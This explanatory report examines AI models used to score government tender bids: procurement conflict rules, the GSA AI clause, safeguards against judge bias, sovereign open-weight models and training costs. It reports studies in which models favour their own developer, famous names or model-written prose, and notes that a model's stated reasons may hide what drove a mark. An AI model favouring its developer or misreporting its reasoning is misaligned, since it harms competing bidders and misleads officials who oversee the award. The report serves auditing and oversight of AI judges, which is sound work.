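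According to Haynes Boone's *Preventing the Fox from Guarding the Henhouse*, Congress ordered clearer conflict-of-interest rules in 2022 after a public outcry over a consultancy that advised drug companies and their regulator at the same time. The resulting proposal, *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (Federal Register, 2025), defines impaired objectivity to include any financial interest that might bias a company's advice. That could cover a developer that owns a tenth of the firm behind bid D. Bidders would also have to disclose their conflicts.

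The proposal would still exempt many scoring tools. It excludes purchases below a threshold ($250,000 at the time), and the Brazilian court's system would have cost about $20,000 a year. It also exempts purchases of commercial products, and subcontracts for commercial products or services. If a software company sold the agency a scoring tool and rented the model inside it from A's developer, the disclosure duty would probably not extend past the software company to A's developer.

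The government has not adopted the proposal. The FAR Council, which writes the regulation, is replacing all of it, and its new text for the part on business ethics leaves the proposal out. According to Wiley's *FAR Overhaul Rulemaking*, the council proposed in September 2026 to revise parts including the one that contains the existing conflict rules. Agencies can already depart from the codified text, and the General Services Administration (GSA) has used a substitute for that part since November 2025.

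In the European Union, Article 24 of Directive 2014/24 requires public buyers to prevent, identify and remedy conflicts of interest. The definition must at least cover staff of the buyer, or of a procurement service provider acting for it, who can influence the outcome and have a financial or personal interest in it. National law may define conflicts more broadly. A company that provides the technical infrastructure for awarding contracts can be a procurement service provider, so the supplier of a scoring tool might qualify. But the definition concerns the supplier's staff, and it would be hard to apply to an engineer who trained the model a year before the tender. If no milder remedy works, the buyer may exclude a bidder over a conflict.

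The conflict-of-interest rules in the UK's Procurement Act 2023 cover any person who acts for the public body and influences its decisions. A company can be a "person" in English law, so a firm hired to mark bids would count, but a developer whose model officials run themselves might not. A more useful provision requires the body to assess its conflicts before a tender and, if a reasonable person might wrongly believe that one exists, to record how it will show otherwise. A ministry that uses a developer's model to score that developer's own bid could hardly leave this out of its assessment.

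All three systems cover a firm that officials hire to mark bids. It is doubtful whether they also cover a developer whose model officials only rent, and a court may have to decide. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reported in October that no federal acquisition rule governs how US agencies use AI to evaluate bids. A ministry is still free to treat the developer as it would treat a consultant.

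### What the GSA clause adds

The GSA, which runs government-wide contracts for other US agencies, now has a standard contract clause for buying language models. It took effect on October 19, 2026 as a departure from the agency's regulations, and formal rulemaking will follow. The clause applies when the government buys a model, a chatbot or a similar product and puts government data through it, according to Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). It would therefore cover a model bought for scoring. The clause overrides the developer's terms of service where the two conflict.

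The final wording on neutrality is mild. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies had objected to parts of the draft, including its "unbiased AI principles". That term has mostly been removed. Contractors must now use "reasonable efforts" to make the model prioritise accuracy and objectivity when users ask for facts or analysis, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). The clause targets political slant more than favouritism towards a company, but the government may test a model for bias and for "other factors" of its choosing. An agency could use that right to run the name-swapping experiments described earlier on the model it plans to use.

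Contractors must report within seven days any change that materially increases bias in the model's answers. This helps when a model changes between tenders, but only if the developer notices the increased bias. A developer that never tests how its model scores the developer's own bids will have nothing to report, and an agency could finish scoring before the notice arrives. The government may suspend its use of the model at any time.

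The June draft also prohibited contractors from using government data to train models or for commercial purposes, according to PubKGroup. The law firm Alston & Bird explained that the draft defined this data as everything the government submits to the model and everything the model generates in return. Bid C would count as government data once an official uploaded it. Under the final clause, cloud hosts and support firms may access government data only as far as the work requires. C would still have to trust its competitor to comply.

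Neither Will nor Wiley describes any requirement that a developer disclose its stake in a tender its model will help decide. An agency would have to add that term itself.

### Hiding the names

The simplest technical safeguard is to use software to replace each company, product and model name with a neutral label, such as "Bidder 2", before the text reaches the model. This removes the most direct source of developer bias, because the model no longer receives the names it might favour.

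The University of Zurich study gives some support for this. Four models agreed with one another more than 90 percent of the time when they assessed statements without a source. When the researchers attributed the same statements to invented sources, agreement fell sharply and sometimes disappeared. On topics such as Taiwan's sovereignty, DeepSeek's model reduced its agreement with a text by up to 75 percent when the text was attributed to a Chinese author. The models were judging opinions on controversial subjects, so the size of the effect is a poor guide to how large it would be when models mark a technical plan.

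When a government buys AI, it is hard to mask which company wrote each bid. A bid may give the length of text the product can handle, its price per million tokens, its scores on public tests and the number of people who use it. Any one of these could identify a large developer. If officials delete all of them, they delete much of what they need to evaluate. Officials can test the masking by asking the model to guess who wrote each bid. With four bidders, random guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so a much higher rate would mean that the masking had failed.

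Masking a bidder's name as "Bidder 2" also leaves the prose unchanged, so a model that prefers text written by a model will still prefer it. A British ministry could not easily correct for this by asking bidders how they wrote their bids. As Beriro explains in *AI and procurement*, government guidance from 2024 tells public bodies not to score or otherwise use answers about whether a supplier used AI to write a response. Asking which model the product runs on is different, because that model is part of what the ministry is buying.

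Officials can also leave the judge's name and developer out of its system prompt. This worked for GPT-4o in the word-matching test, but not for the two OpenAI models in Pinkowish's experiment. It is free and worth doing, but it works only if the ministry controls the whole prompt. A ministry that buys a finished tool should insist on seeing its system prompt and approving any changes.

### Changing the order and scoring twice

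A model that sees all the bids together may favour the first or the last. Rotation deals with this. The ministry runs the scoring four times, moving each bid up one place and the first bid to the end, so that every bid appears once in every place. It then averages the marks. A mark from the model can be thought of as a sum:

mark = fair mark + position effect + developer bias + random error

After a full rotation, every bid has appeared once in each position, so position effects add the same amount to each bid's average score and no longer change the ranking. This assumes that the effect depends only on position. If a bid also scores lower because it follows a very good one, the ministry needs to use all 24 possible orders of the four bids. Averaging also reduces random error, but not developer bias.

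A ministry can avoid position bias among bids by giving the model one bid at a time with the marking guide. This suits a tender with published criteria, although the model may apply the guide a little more strictly to some bids than to others.

Germani and Spitale, who ran the Zurich study, recommend that officials detect bias towards names by scoring every bid twice, once with the names and once without. If the model gives bid A 51 points for quality with the name and 48 without it, while C gets 49 both times, A wins only when the names are included and otherwise loses to C. The ministry then knows that the name decides the contract. It should announce beforehand which score will count.

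A difference between a bid's named and masked scores does not prove that the name caused it, because models also react to trivial changes. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, gave seven open-weight models pairs of legal scenarios that were identical except that two countries had swapped roles. Swapping the countries made the answers more inconsistent than rewording only the opening sentence did, but the rewording alone still had a substantial effect. A ministry should therefore reword its instructions slightly, score the bids again, and measure how much the scores change. If they change by two points, a three-point gap between the named and masked scores is weak evidence of bias.

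Even a real gap between the masked and unmasked scores may have an innocent explanation. Masking removes information that may deserve some credit under the published criteria, such as a developer's record of running large services. Scoring twice shows officials which bids to examine, but they still have to decide whether the extra points were earned.

### Keeping interested developers out

None of these steps removes the conflict, because A's developer still supplies the judge. To remove it, the ministry has to bar a developer's model from scoring any tender in which the developer has an interest. Each bidder would declare which models its product uses, who made them, and which AI developers own shares in the bidder. The ministry would then choose a scoring model from a developer that appears in none of the declarations.

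Some researchers already follow a simple version of this rule. Abboud and colleagues chose Claude Opus 4.5 to grade the answers in their experiment partly because they were not testing any other Anthropic model, so it graded no answers from its own model family.

Using a judge whose developer gains nothing directly from the award, either as a bidder or through API fees, is a stronger measure than masking. It also keeps C's price and design away from a rival bidder. But the ministry learns who has an interest only when the bids arrive, so it must already have contracts with several developers and a tested scoring set-up for each of their models.

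The ministry could instead keep the scoring model and bar its developer from bidding, as the US rules bar companies that write specifications. This would be a bad choice for scoring, because the ministry would lose bid A, and perhaps B, to keep a subscription worth a tiny fraction of the contract. The ban would also give the best developers a reason to refuse to supply scoring models.

Declarations cover only what bidders know and admit. A local firm might not know that an investment fund among its shareholders is partly owned by a model developer. Checking company registers would catch some of these ties, but rarely those that run through private funds or foreign holding companies. A missed shareholding is unlikely to bias the marks, but a losing bidder who finds it can cite it in an appeal.

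The larger weakness is in tenders for AI itself. In the example, bids A and B involve one developer, C another, and D whichever company made its open-weight model. The ministry has to find a fourth developer, which competes with the other three elsewhere. Read strictly, the American rule against evaluating "a competitor's" offers would bar the fourth developer too, unless the ministry had safeguards. Almost any developer would be suitable for a road salt tender.

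### Several judges

If no single developer is neutral, the ministry can use models from several and compare their marks. The method of combining the marks affects how much bias remains. Suppose A's developer supplies one of three judges, and its model gives A and B three extra points each, while the other two judges mark fairly. Averaging the marks raises A's and B's scores by one point each. Taking the median, or middle mark, adds nothing as long as the other two judges agree.

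The table applies this to the ministry's tender. In the last row, all three judges share a bias, and each takes three points off C's bid because C's staff wrote it without a model.

| Marks used | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's developer's model alone | 83.0 | 82.6 | 82.7 | 78.0 | A |
| Average of three judges | 81.0 | 80.6 | 82.7 | 78.0 | C |
| Median of three judges | 80.0 | 79.6 | 82.7 | 78.0 | C |
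| Median, with a shared bias against C's prose | 80.0 | 79.6 | 79.7 | 78.0 | A |

The shared bias is more dangerous, because the three judges would agree and officials would take their agreement as reassurance. It is also realistic. All five models in Żatuchin's reanalysis tended to prefer model-written text to human writing, and the Zurich study found a strong bias against Chinese authors in all four of its models, including DeepSeek's. If bid D ran on a Chinese open-weight model, judges from three countries might all mark it down. Adding judges protects against biases that only one model has, and developer bias is usually one of these.

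Poli-Bias offers some direct evidence that a second judge is useful. Abboud and colleagues had GLM-4.7, from a different model family, regrade every pair of answers that Claude had graded. Both judges ranked the models consistently and supported the same main conclusions. Hiding the countries' names from the judges changed the scores only slightly, and Claude agreed reasonably well with two people who graded 50 pairs without seeing its marks. The researchers also had each pair graded in both orders and averaged the results. The experiment shows that a small team can combine most of these safeguards. But ranking seven models across 5,600 pairs tolerates more error than choosing one winner from four bids, where the sample is too small for the judges' errors to even out.

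Using several models as judges is cheap. Three models, each scoring the bids in four orders and both with and without names, make 24 runs. Even if each run cost about $10, as much as a whole case in the Brazilian system, the total would be $240 for a contract of around ten million euros. The main drawback is that confidentiality is harder to protect when three companies receive every bid instead of one.

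### People mark first

The last safeguard limits the model to checking a human panel's marks. The panel marks all the bids and records its scores before anyone runs the model. The model then marks them too, and wherever the two marks differ by more than a set amount, say three points, the panel rereads the bidder's answer and records why it kept or changed its mark.

British lawyers recommend something similar. Ward Hadaway's *Procurement in a Nutshell* advises public bodies to disclose their use of AI in the tender documents, keep detailed records of how the tool works, and leave critical judgements to qualified evaluators. Beriro goes further and calls it "very risky" to rely on AI for evaluation at present. A public body has to explain each score to losing bidders, which is already hard when people do the scoring, and a bidder can more easily challenge a decision that nobody can explain.

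Officials must choose their own marks before they see the model's. If they see its 51 first, they may settle on 50 without noticing its influence. A biased model can still influence officials who mark first, through its choice of which marks to question. If it questions low marks for bidder A but never high ones, the panel will keep rereading A's answers for reasons to add points, and may find a few. Officials can counter this by also rereading a random sample of the answers on which the model and the panel agreed.

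A ministry that follows this procedure saves little work, since its officials still read every bid. It does get a check for careless marking, which may be worth a few hundred dollars, but this benefit is much smaller than the one that attracts governments to AI scoring.

Whichever safeguards it chooses, the ministry should be able to show later what it did. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) offers a checklist for anyone who uses a language model as a judge. It covers the model's version and the date of use, the full instructions, how the final score was computed, whether there was one judge or several, and how the users tested it. It also covers whether the model is proprietary and, if so, whether an open alternative exists. The ministry can explain a score from these records, but it cannot use them to recreate a model that the developer has withdrawn.

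### The tender with every safeguard in place

Suppose the ministry uses all of these measures. It bars the developers behind A, B, C and D from supplying a judge, masks the names as far as it can, and leaves the judges' identities out of their prompts. Its officials mark the bids first. Three models from other developers then mark each bid separately, and the ministry takes the median of the models' marks. A developer would find it very hard to win the contract through a bias towards its own name, and C should keep its 2.7-point lead unless the officials misjudge the bids.

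The panel needs three developers with no part in the tender, in addition to the about three that are involved in it. Some ministries may not be able to find six developers whose models they can use and are good enough to mark bids, especially if the ministries work in a small language or are not allowed to send documents abroad. A ministry short of judges could use two models and let the human panel settle any disagreement.

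These safeguards leave some problems unsolved. If all the commercial models give higher scores to polished model-written prose, the check will have the same bias whichever model the ministry picks. A hidden shareholding may still come to light after the award. The developer of every judging model also receives the bids. None of these developers is competing for this contract, but any of them could use a rival's prices when bidding for the next one, even if its own contract forbids it.

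A ministry also can't control whether a commercial model stays available. In June 2026 parts of the US National Security Agency lost access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model during the company's dispute with the government, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access* (2026). Losing a model need not seriously disrupt scoring, because a ministry with three models judging bids can continue with two, and one whose officials score bids first can continue with none. Switching models in the middle of a tender would be worse, because bidders could argue that the ministry had not scored them all the same way.

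### Would this be enough?

Commercial models with safeguards would probably be adequate for most public purchases. A developer has no stake in who supplies road salt or school meals, so the ministry needs little more than masked names and human evaluators. Where the developer does have a stake, the measured biases are often small. The largest gap in the converted product ratings, 2.47 points, would not have overturned C's lead, and using the median of three judges would have removed most of it. American law already allows a company with a conflict of interest to evaluate bids if proper safeguards are in place, and it would be odd to hold software that only checks people's marks to a stricter standard than a consultant who sets them. A public model would also not obviously do better on the remaining problems, because it would be trained on much the same text as the commercial ones and could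 easily develop the same biases toward model-written prose and famous names.

The opposing argument concerns tenders in which AI companies are themselves bidders. The safeguards are weakest there, because names are hardest to mask and every possible judge comes from a competitor. These contracts may also decide which company a government depends on for years. The ministry has to take too much on trust, because it cannot confirm which version of a model answered, whether the developer kept the bids, or who owns a share in whom. When C appeals, the ministry may be unable to repeat the scoring. Even if the safeguards reduce bias, C can still complain that a rival company handled its bid and helped to judge it.

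That complaint is justified, and masking, rotation and averaging cannot resolve it. But most of it concerns who runs the model and who can change it, rather than who trained it. A ministry could run a fixed copy of an open-weight model on its own computers, which would let it keep bids away from the developer and repeat the scoring on appeal without training its own model.

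## Ways for a government to get a model it controls

A model is sovereign if a government or its public institutions control its weights, operation and updates. A government can run an open-weight model unchanged on its own computers, or post-train it first. It can also continue pretraining the model on new text, such as the country's laws and text in its languages, and then post-train it. The most ambitious option is to pretrain a model from scratch.

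*Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a guide to these choices for governments. Some of its authors led or worked on two of the best-known public models, Singapore's SEA-LION and Switzerland's Apertus, so they know the work first-hand but also have a reason to think well of it. The paper doesn't recommend one route for every country, and it notes that neither Singapore nor Switzerland requires officials to use its own model for everything.

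### Running an open-weight model unchanged

The ministry needs the model's weights, servers with AI chips, and software to run the model. Its staff download the weights, record a digital fingerprint of the file, load the file on machines with no outside connection, and write the system prompt. The equipment can be modest. Swiss AI's *Apertus v1.5 8B* gives instructions for running the larger Apertus model across four chips. The model still behaves as its developer trained it, but the developer cannot reach the computers it runs on.

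This removes several ways a developer's interests could influence an award. Bids stay inside the ministry, the model cannot change between tenders, and a review body can repeat the scoring. Nobody can switch off a copy that the ministry already holds. European officials were reminded of the risk of losing access in June 2026, when a US authority blocked companies outside the United States from using Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model, according to *AI made in Germany* (Ermisch, 2026).

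The developer's preferences remain, because they are in the weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, favoured OpenAI in Pinkowish's experiment. If OpenAI were the company behind bid A, a ministry running that model would have a private and stable judge that might still be biased. But a stable bias is easier to deal with, because officials can test the model thousands of times, knowing that it is the one they will use.

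Some vendors also sell a dedicated copy of a closed model that runs in a government-approved cloud. Lu and colleagues note that this keeps the version stable and sensitive data in a controlled environment. But the vendor still decides how long the licence lasts, and the ministry cannot retrain the model as it likes or give it to a court.

### Post-training an open model

Post-training takes a model that somebody else has pretrained and trains it further on examples of the work it should do. In the first step, supervised fine-tuning, each example pairs a request with a good answer. For scoring, the request might contain the marking guide and a passage from an old bid, and the answer would be the mark a careful panel gave, with its reasons. Training adjusts the weights to make the model more likely to write that answer. The second step, preference training, uses ratings of several answers to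 the same request to make the model favour the better ones. The ministry gets a new set of weights, which it can run in the same way as the original.

The Swiss canton of Ticino has used a fine-tuned version of Apertus for its in-house translation service since about March 2026, according to the Swiss AI Initiative's *Fully Open Foundation Model for Sovereign AI*. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS, 2026) explains that the service lets officials translate sensitive documents without a commercial provider. The migration office benefits most because it handles personal documents in many languages.

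Post-training would let the ministry directly adjust the model's preferences when scoring bids. The ministry could train the model to give the same mark to bids that are identical except for the company's name. It could also train the model to follow the marking guide when a bid is well written but does not answer the question.

If the examples come from panels that were generous to companies they already knew, the model will learn to be generous to those companies too. Old bids also contain trade secrets, and a model can reproduce text it was trained on, so a ministry that fine-tunes on real bids must guard the new weights as carefully as the bids.

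### How Singapore moved from building to adapting

Post-training is a poor way to teach a model a language it barely knows. Continued pretraining works better because it resumes the model's original training, predicting the next token, on text the government has chosen. The government then post-trains the model as before. Singapore turned to this approach after trying to build everything itself.

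SEA-LION is a family of government-funded models for Southeast Asian languages. Singapore decided to build it in late 2022, around the time ChatGPT came out, mainly so that its own engineers would learn how to train language models. Concern about sending sensitive material through commercial APIs was a secondary reason. The team wanted companies to be able to adopt SEA-LION, but the licence for the best open model available, Meta's first LLaMA, forbade commercial use. So the team pretrained two small models from scratch, with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and released them in late 2023.

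By the second version, developers had released stronger models under freer licences, but these were still weak in Khmer, Burmese and Lao. The leading companies were using so many parameters and so much text that full pretraining was no longer practical for a government team, which could use only text it had a legal right to. The team therefore continued pretraining open models on regional text, first at 8 billion parameters and then, in version 3, at 70 billion.

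Lu and colleagues give figures for the 70-billion-parameter model, which derives from Meta's Llama. It received 200 billion tokens of continued pretraining, then 12.3 million pairs of instructions and answers in English and 4.5 million in Southeast Asian languages. Meta had pretrained Llama 3 on more than 15 trillion tokens, so the new text was a small part of the total:

share of new text = 0.2 trillion ÷ (15 trillion + 0.2 trillion) = about 1.3 percent

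This share is only a rough measure of influence, since text used late in training may have more effect. But it shows that Meta chose nearly all the text the model was trained on before post-training.

Version 4 of SEA-LION has 27 billion parameters, down from 70 billion. Users in the region had told the team that they preferred smaller models, which cost less to deploy and run. The team had also concluded that SEA-LION did not need to compete with the largest models, because other developers kept releasing good open ones. This is a useful precedent for a ministry that wants a model for one task.

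Finding text was harder than the team expected. Some local knowledge, for example about farming or the lives of migrant workers, was not online, so the team collected it in interviews. Synthetic text was quicker to produce, but people had to check it. A ministry training a model for procurement would also have trouble finding text, because bids and panels' notes are rarely public.

SEA-LION gives Singapore control over the weights and where they run, but several versions are built on models from companies that might bid. One is based on Google's Gemma, in addition to the Llama version. If Google bid for the ministry's letter-drafting contract, a judge derived from Gemma could read the bids without sending them to Google, but it might still have preferences learned from Google's training.

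AI Singapore, the programme behind SEA-LION, has since adapted Apertus as well. Leslie Teo of AI Singapore told Swissinfo that the programme chose Apertus because "you need to know exactly what data was used and how it was trained" (*One year on, has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, 2026).

### How Switzerland pretrained Apertus

Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). Switzerland had just opened a large public supercomputer, Alps, and researchers wanted to find out whether they could train a model as large as Apertus on it. They pretrained from scratch partly to respect the rights of people who own text, which is difficult when starting from a model that a company has trained on undisclosed data.

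In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) prepared the text from public collections of web pages, taking the two million domains that supplied the most text, half of them English. They removed pages from sites whose owners had told AI crawlers in January 2025 to stay away, including copies from as early as 2013. This removed about 8 percent of the English text and 4 percent of the rest. They replaced details such as email addresses and bank account numbers with markers. In nine languages, they also dropped the 5 percent of documents that a classifier rated most toxic.

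The larger of the two models has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1,811 languages, with about 40 percent of the text not in English. The team started with general web text and gradually added more mathematics and code. In the last stage, it used the most carefully filtered pages, along with Wikipedia, translations and sample tasks. The team then trained the model on longer and longer documents to increase the text it could handle at once from 4,096 tokens to 65,536.

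During pretraining, the team left about 2 percent of the tokens out of the calculation that adjusts the weights, to keep the model from memorizing whole passages. This largely stopped it from reciting texts, even ones that had appeared 128 times in the training data. A ministry could try the same method when training on confidential bids, but it would have to test whether this also protects a single figure, such as a price.

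The team then trained the model on about four million examples of requests and answers. They filtered out names such as "OpenAI" and "Anthropic", which might have confused Apertus about its origin or led it to imitate the style of other companies' models. Next, the team used about 453,000 prompts for preference training. Two of Meta's Llama models and three of Alibaba's Qwen models, all open-weight, generated answers, and Apertus generated ten of its own for each prompt. A model derived from Llama scored the answers to ordinary questions. For controversial questions, Qwen3-32B scored how well each answer followed the Swiss AI Charter, a set of eleven principles that the team based on Swiss constitutional values.

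Training used an answer's rank among Apertus's own ten answers, rather than its raw score:

reward = number of the ten answers that score no higher ÷ 10

An answer that matched or beat eight of the ten had a reward of 0.8. Training made answers with high rewards more likely and those with low rewards less likely, so Apertus learned what a good answer looks like partly from the judgements of models made by Meta and Alibaba.

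The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026. The team continued pretraining its existing 70-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion more tokens of text, images and sound instead of starting again, and quadrupled the amount the model could handle at once to 262,144 tokens (Xu, Turki and colleagues, *Apertus 1.5*, 2026). It published the weights, the training data, the code and a charter for the model's behaviour. It plans to release Apertus 2.0 in 2027, according to Swissinfo.

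### Soofi S and Amália

Germany trained its model on even more text. A consortium of six research institutes and two start-ups developed Soofi S for German-language work. Training began in March 2026 in a Deutsche Telekom computing centre in Munich and used up to 1,024 AI chips at once. It covered 27 trillion tokens of text and code, an amount typical of pretraining from scratch. The consortium announced the model in mid-June. Jörg Bienert, whose organisation coordinates the project, told Ermisch that the consortium publishes the data needed to recreate the model.

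Portugal launched Amália soon afterwards. *Portugal Launches 'Amália,' an Open-Source AI Model Built for European Portuguese* (Jungco, 2026), published in early July, called it the country's first open-source AI model for European Portuguese. A ministry could run an open model like this on its own machines. But a losing bidder can't tell from the labels "open-source" and "national" whose weights the developers started from, or which companies' models generated the training examples. A ministry should ask about both before letting any public model score bids.

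### What a public model can inherit

The first route takes the least work and already gives the ministry a private judge that doesn't change. The other routes also give it influence over the model's preferences.

| Route | What the government supplies | Whose preferences may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, unchanged | Computers and a system prompt | The original developer's |
| Post-training | Also examples and ratings | The original developer's, where post-training leaves them in place, and any in the examples |
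| Continued pretraining and post-training | Also billions of tokens of chosen text | The same, though perhaps weaker |
| Pretraining from scratch | All the training text | Any in web text, and those of models that wrote or rated the examples |

An adapted model starts with all of the original developer's weights, so the original model's preferences might survive. Lehr and colleagues found that GPT-4o's preference followed the identity in its system prompt. A preference like that might disappear once post-training gives the model a new name and a new owner, although the model might then favour the new owner. Pinkowish found a preference that did not depend on such a prompt, so it might survive post-training.

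Neither experiment compared a model before and after another organisation adapted it, so the experiments do not show whether post-training removes a developer's preference, hides it only in the situations the training examples covered, or has no effect. A government that builds on Llama or Gemma should assume that some preference may remain until its own tests show otherwise.

It could repeat Pinkowish's test on the original model and on the adapted one, and compare how far each exceeds the 25 percent expected by chance:

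share of the preference that survives = (adapted model's percentage − 25) ÷ (original model's percentage − 25)

Suppose the original model picked its developer in 60 percent of runs and the adapted model did so in 40 percent. Measured against a baseline of 25 percent, the preference would have fallen from 35 percentage points to 15, so about 43 percent of it would have survived. Apertus 1.5 would suit a more detailed version of this test because its team has published the weights after each main stage of post-training, so researchers could find the stage at which a preference appeared.

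Pretraining from scratch avoids inherited weights, but other companies' models can still affect the result through the training examples. This can easily happen even to a careful team, as it did with Apertus. Besides the answers and ratings from Llama and Qwen, its examples included nearly 300,000 from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Removing companies' names from this material is sensible and probably deals with the most obvious way of passing on a preference, but it doesn't remove preferences that involve no names. If the scoring model gave higher ratings to confident prose with many headings, Apertus would learn to favour that style too, and might give higher marks to bids written in it. This would help any bidder that writes with a similar model, so it is a weaker conflict than a preference for Meta's or Alibaba's own products. Hernández-Cano and colleagues'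 report has no evaluation chapter devoted to favouritism between companies.

Training on web text can also bias a model towards famous companies. A bidder who suspects this can at least search the public training data of Apertus and Soofi S to see how it describes each company, but only Meta and Alibaba can search the data used to train Llama and Qwen.

### Starting from a Chinese model

The best open-weight models now come from Chinese developers such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, so a government that wants the most capable starting point will have to consider one. Running the model on the ministry's own isolated computers avoids the main worry about Chinese AI services, that data will end up in China.

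In Europe or North America, a Chinese model may even carry less risk of a conflict of interest. The obvious Western alternatives come from OpenAI, Google, Meta and the French company Mistral. Lu and colleagues report that Mistral and the German software company SAP already have a partnership with the French and German governments to supply AI for public administration. Any of these companies is more likely than Alibaba to bid for the ministry's contract or to supply a model to a bidder. The earlier code-review and Zurich experiments also found no sign that Chinese models favour Chinese developers or authors.

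Bid D could still be a problem, since the local firm might be using Qwen too. The developers also do not publish their training data, and Ermisch points out that users of DeepSeek cannot know what its developers may have censored. That would probably matter little when the model marks a plan for drafting letters to citizens, but it would matter more in a tender for telecoms equipment or for a news-monitoring service that covers Taiwan. Even if the model marked fairly, a losing bidder could easily attack the use of a Chinese model in public, and some governments would rule one out on security grounds.

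Size is also a practical obstacle. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters and Kimi K2, another Chinese model, has about a trillion, compared with 70 billion for Apertus. The two Chinese models use only some of their parameters for each token, but the servers must hold them all in memory. Most ministries would need a smaller version.

A government that chooses Apertus still has some link to a Chinese model, because Apertus's developers used Qwen to help write and judge its training examples. This link is much weaker than using Qwen's weights, but a ministry that promises a model free of Chinese influence should know about it.

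### What scoring bids would need on top

None of the four programmes set out to build a model to judge public tenders. Before using a public model for this, a ministry would have to make sure the model can handle a whole bid. The table uses the earlier example of an 80,000-token bid, though the same bid could take more tokens in a language other than English.

| Model | Tokens it can handle at once | Bids of 80,000 tokens that fit |
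|---|---|---|
| SEA-LION based on Gemma, 9 billion parameters | 8,192 | About a tenth of one |
| Apertus 1.0 | 65,536 | About four-fifths of one |
| SEA-LION version 3 based on Llama, 70 billion parameters | About 128,000 | One |
| Apertus 1.5 | 262,144 | Three |

The marking guide and the model's answer also take up space. If the ministry scores one bid at a time, the last two models have enough room. Even if a bid fits, a model may still overlook a sentence on page 140. Officials could test this by putting a required certificate at different places in a long bid and checking whether the model finds it.

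Scanned pages use far more tokens than the same pages as text. Apertus 1.5 turns each block of 16 by 16 pixels into a token, so a scan of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes 4,096 tokens, and 64 such scans are as much as the model can read at once. The ministry should extract the text first and give the model images only of the drawings and tables that need them.

The model also needs to apply the right procurement law. Training can teach it the general rules. Singapore's small Phoenix model, for example, was trained on government policies and legal documents. But thresholds and deadlines change, and old figures stay in the model's weights until it is retrained. It is safer to have ordinary software find the current rule and add it to the request, a method called retrieval. Retrieval can also fail. When the Zurich digital agency Liip tested Apertus in a tool that answers citizens' questions, the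 tool gave a wrong figure for the city's population, partly because the retrieval software had not picked the latest source. New York City closed its own legal chatbot, which had cost over $600,000, after it gave unreliable advice. In a tender, a similar mistake could disqualify a valid bid.

A review body will expect a bid to get the same mark if the model scores it again. Models normally choose each token partly at random, so the ministry has to turn off this randomness or record the settings needed to reproduce it. Small differences in how chips round numbers can also change a result. Xu and colleagues rejected a less precise number format because they found it would have altered 7 percent of the tokens that represent images. The ministry should therefore archive the model's weights, the software, the instructions and a description of the hardware.

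Keeping old weights may conflict with data protection. Swiss AI handles data deletion requests by updating its filters and releasing new versions of Apertus, so it urges users to download new weights every six months. But a ministry facing an appeal needs the version it used for the contested decision. It could probably keep one copy for legal proceedings and use the new weights for later tenders, but its lawyers should settle this before the first award.

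Losing bidders will also want reasons for each mark. The model should quote the passage in the bid that supports each point, and simple software can then check that the passage exists. This may be difficult for Apertus, because Liip found that version 1.5 was more useful than its predecessor and more likely to indicate when it lacked information, but still worse than commercial models at basing every statement on its sources. Apertus 1.5 can write out its reasoning before it answers, but it cannot use tools in that mode, so the ministry's software would have to look up the law beforehand. Any model's written reasons may also omit what influenced the mark, so officials need to test whether the mark changes when they swap names and reword instructions, as well as read the explanations.

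There is little experience of using such models to judge bids. CSCS and Swissinfo describe uses of Apertus including translation, medical research, local journalism and answering citizens' questions. Ermisch suggests Soofi S for analysing technical and regulatory documents, which is closer to reading bids. None of these accounts mentions anyone using Apertus, SEA-LION, Soofi S or Amália to score bids, or testing them for it.

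A ministry could first test an open-weight model without training it. It would give the model the bids and marking guide from a few dozen closed tenders that two panels had marked independently, then check whether the model's marks differed from the panels' marks more than the panels' marks differed from each other. People should set the marks for comparison. Lu and colleagues warn that using one language model to test another creates a "chicken-and-egg" problem, and here it would also bring a commercial developer's judgement back into the process. If the untrained model did well and showed no preference when officials swapped the names on the bids, the ministry would not need the other three routes.

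## What training and running such a model costs

Renting enough chips to pretrain a model like Apertus costs roughly $12 million. Adapting an existing model of the same size costs about $150,000. Experiments, staff and replacement models can add much more to either cost. A leading commercial model can mark every bid in 10,000 tenders for about $50,000. These are all estimates, but a finance ministry can easily redo the calculations with its own numbers.

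### From tokens to dollars

Training takes an enormous number of additions and multiplications. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on a family of open American models, gives the usual approximation:

operations = 6 × parameters × training tokens

For each token, every parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction, and in about four more when the computers work out how to correct it. For the larger Apertus model, the formula gives:

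6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations

Hernández-Cano and colleagues used a more detailed method and arrived at 6.74 × 10^24, only 7 percent more.

The bill depends on how long the chips need for this work. The usual unit is the GPU-hour, one hour of work by one AI chip:

GPU-hours = operations ÷ (operations per chip per second × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

The chips in the Swiss supercomputer nominally peak at 989 trillion operations per second, but in a large training run they spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another. The main Apertus run took around 6 million GPU-hours, with each chip averaging about 312 trillion useful operations per second, a little under a third of the peak. A less experienced team that reached only a sixth of the peak would pay about twice as much to train the same model.

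At an assumed price of $2 an hour, 6 million GPU-hours would cost $12 million. The Swiss team used a public machine and did not rent at this price, so the figure is an estimate of what another government might pay. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume $1.50 to $3.00 an hour, which would put the cost between $9 million and $18 million.

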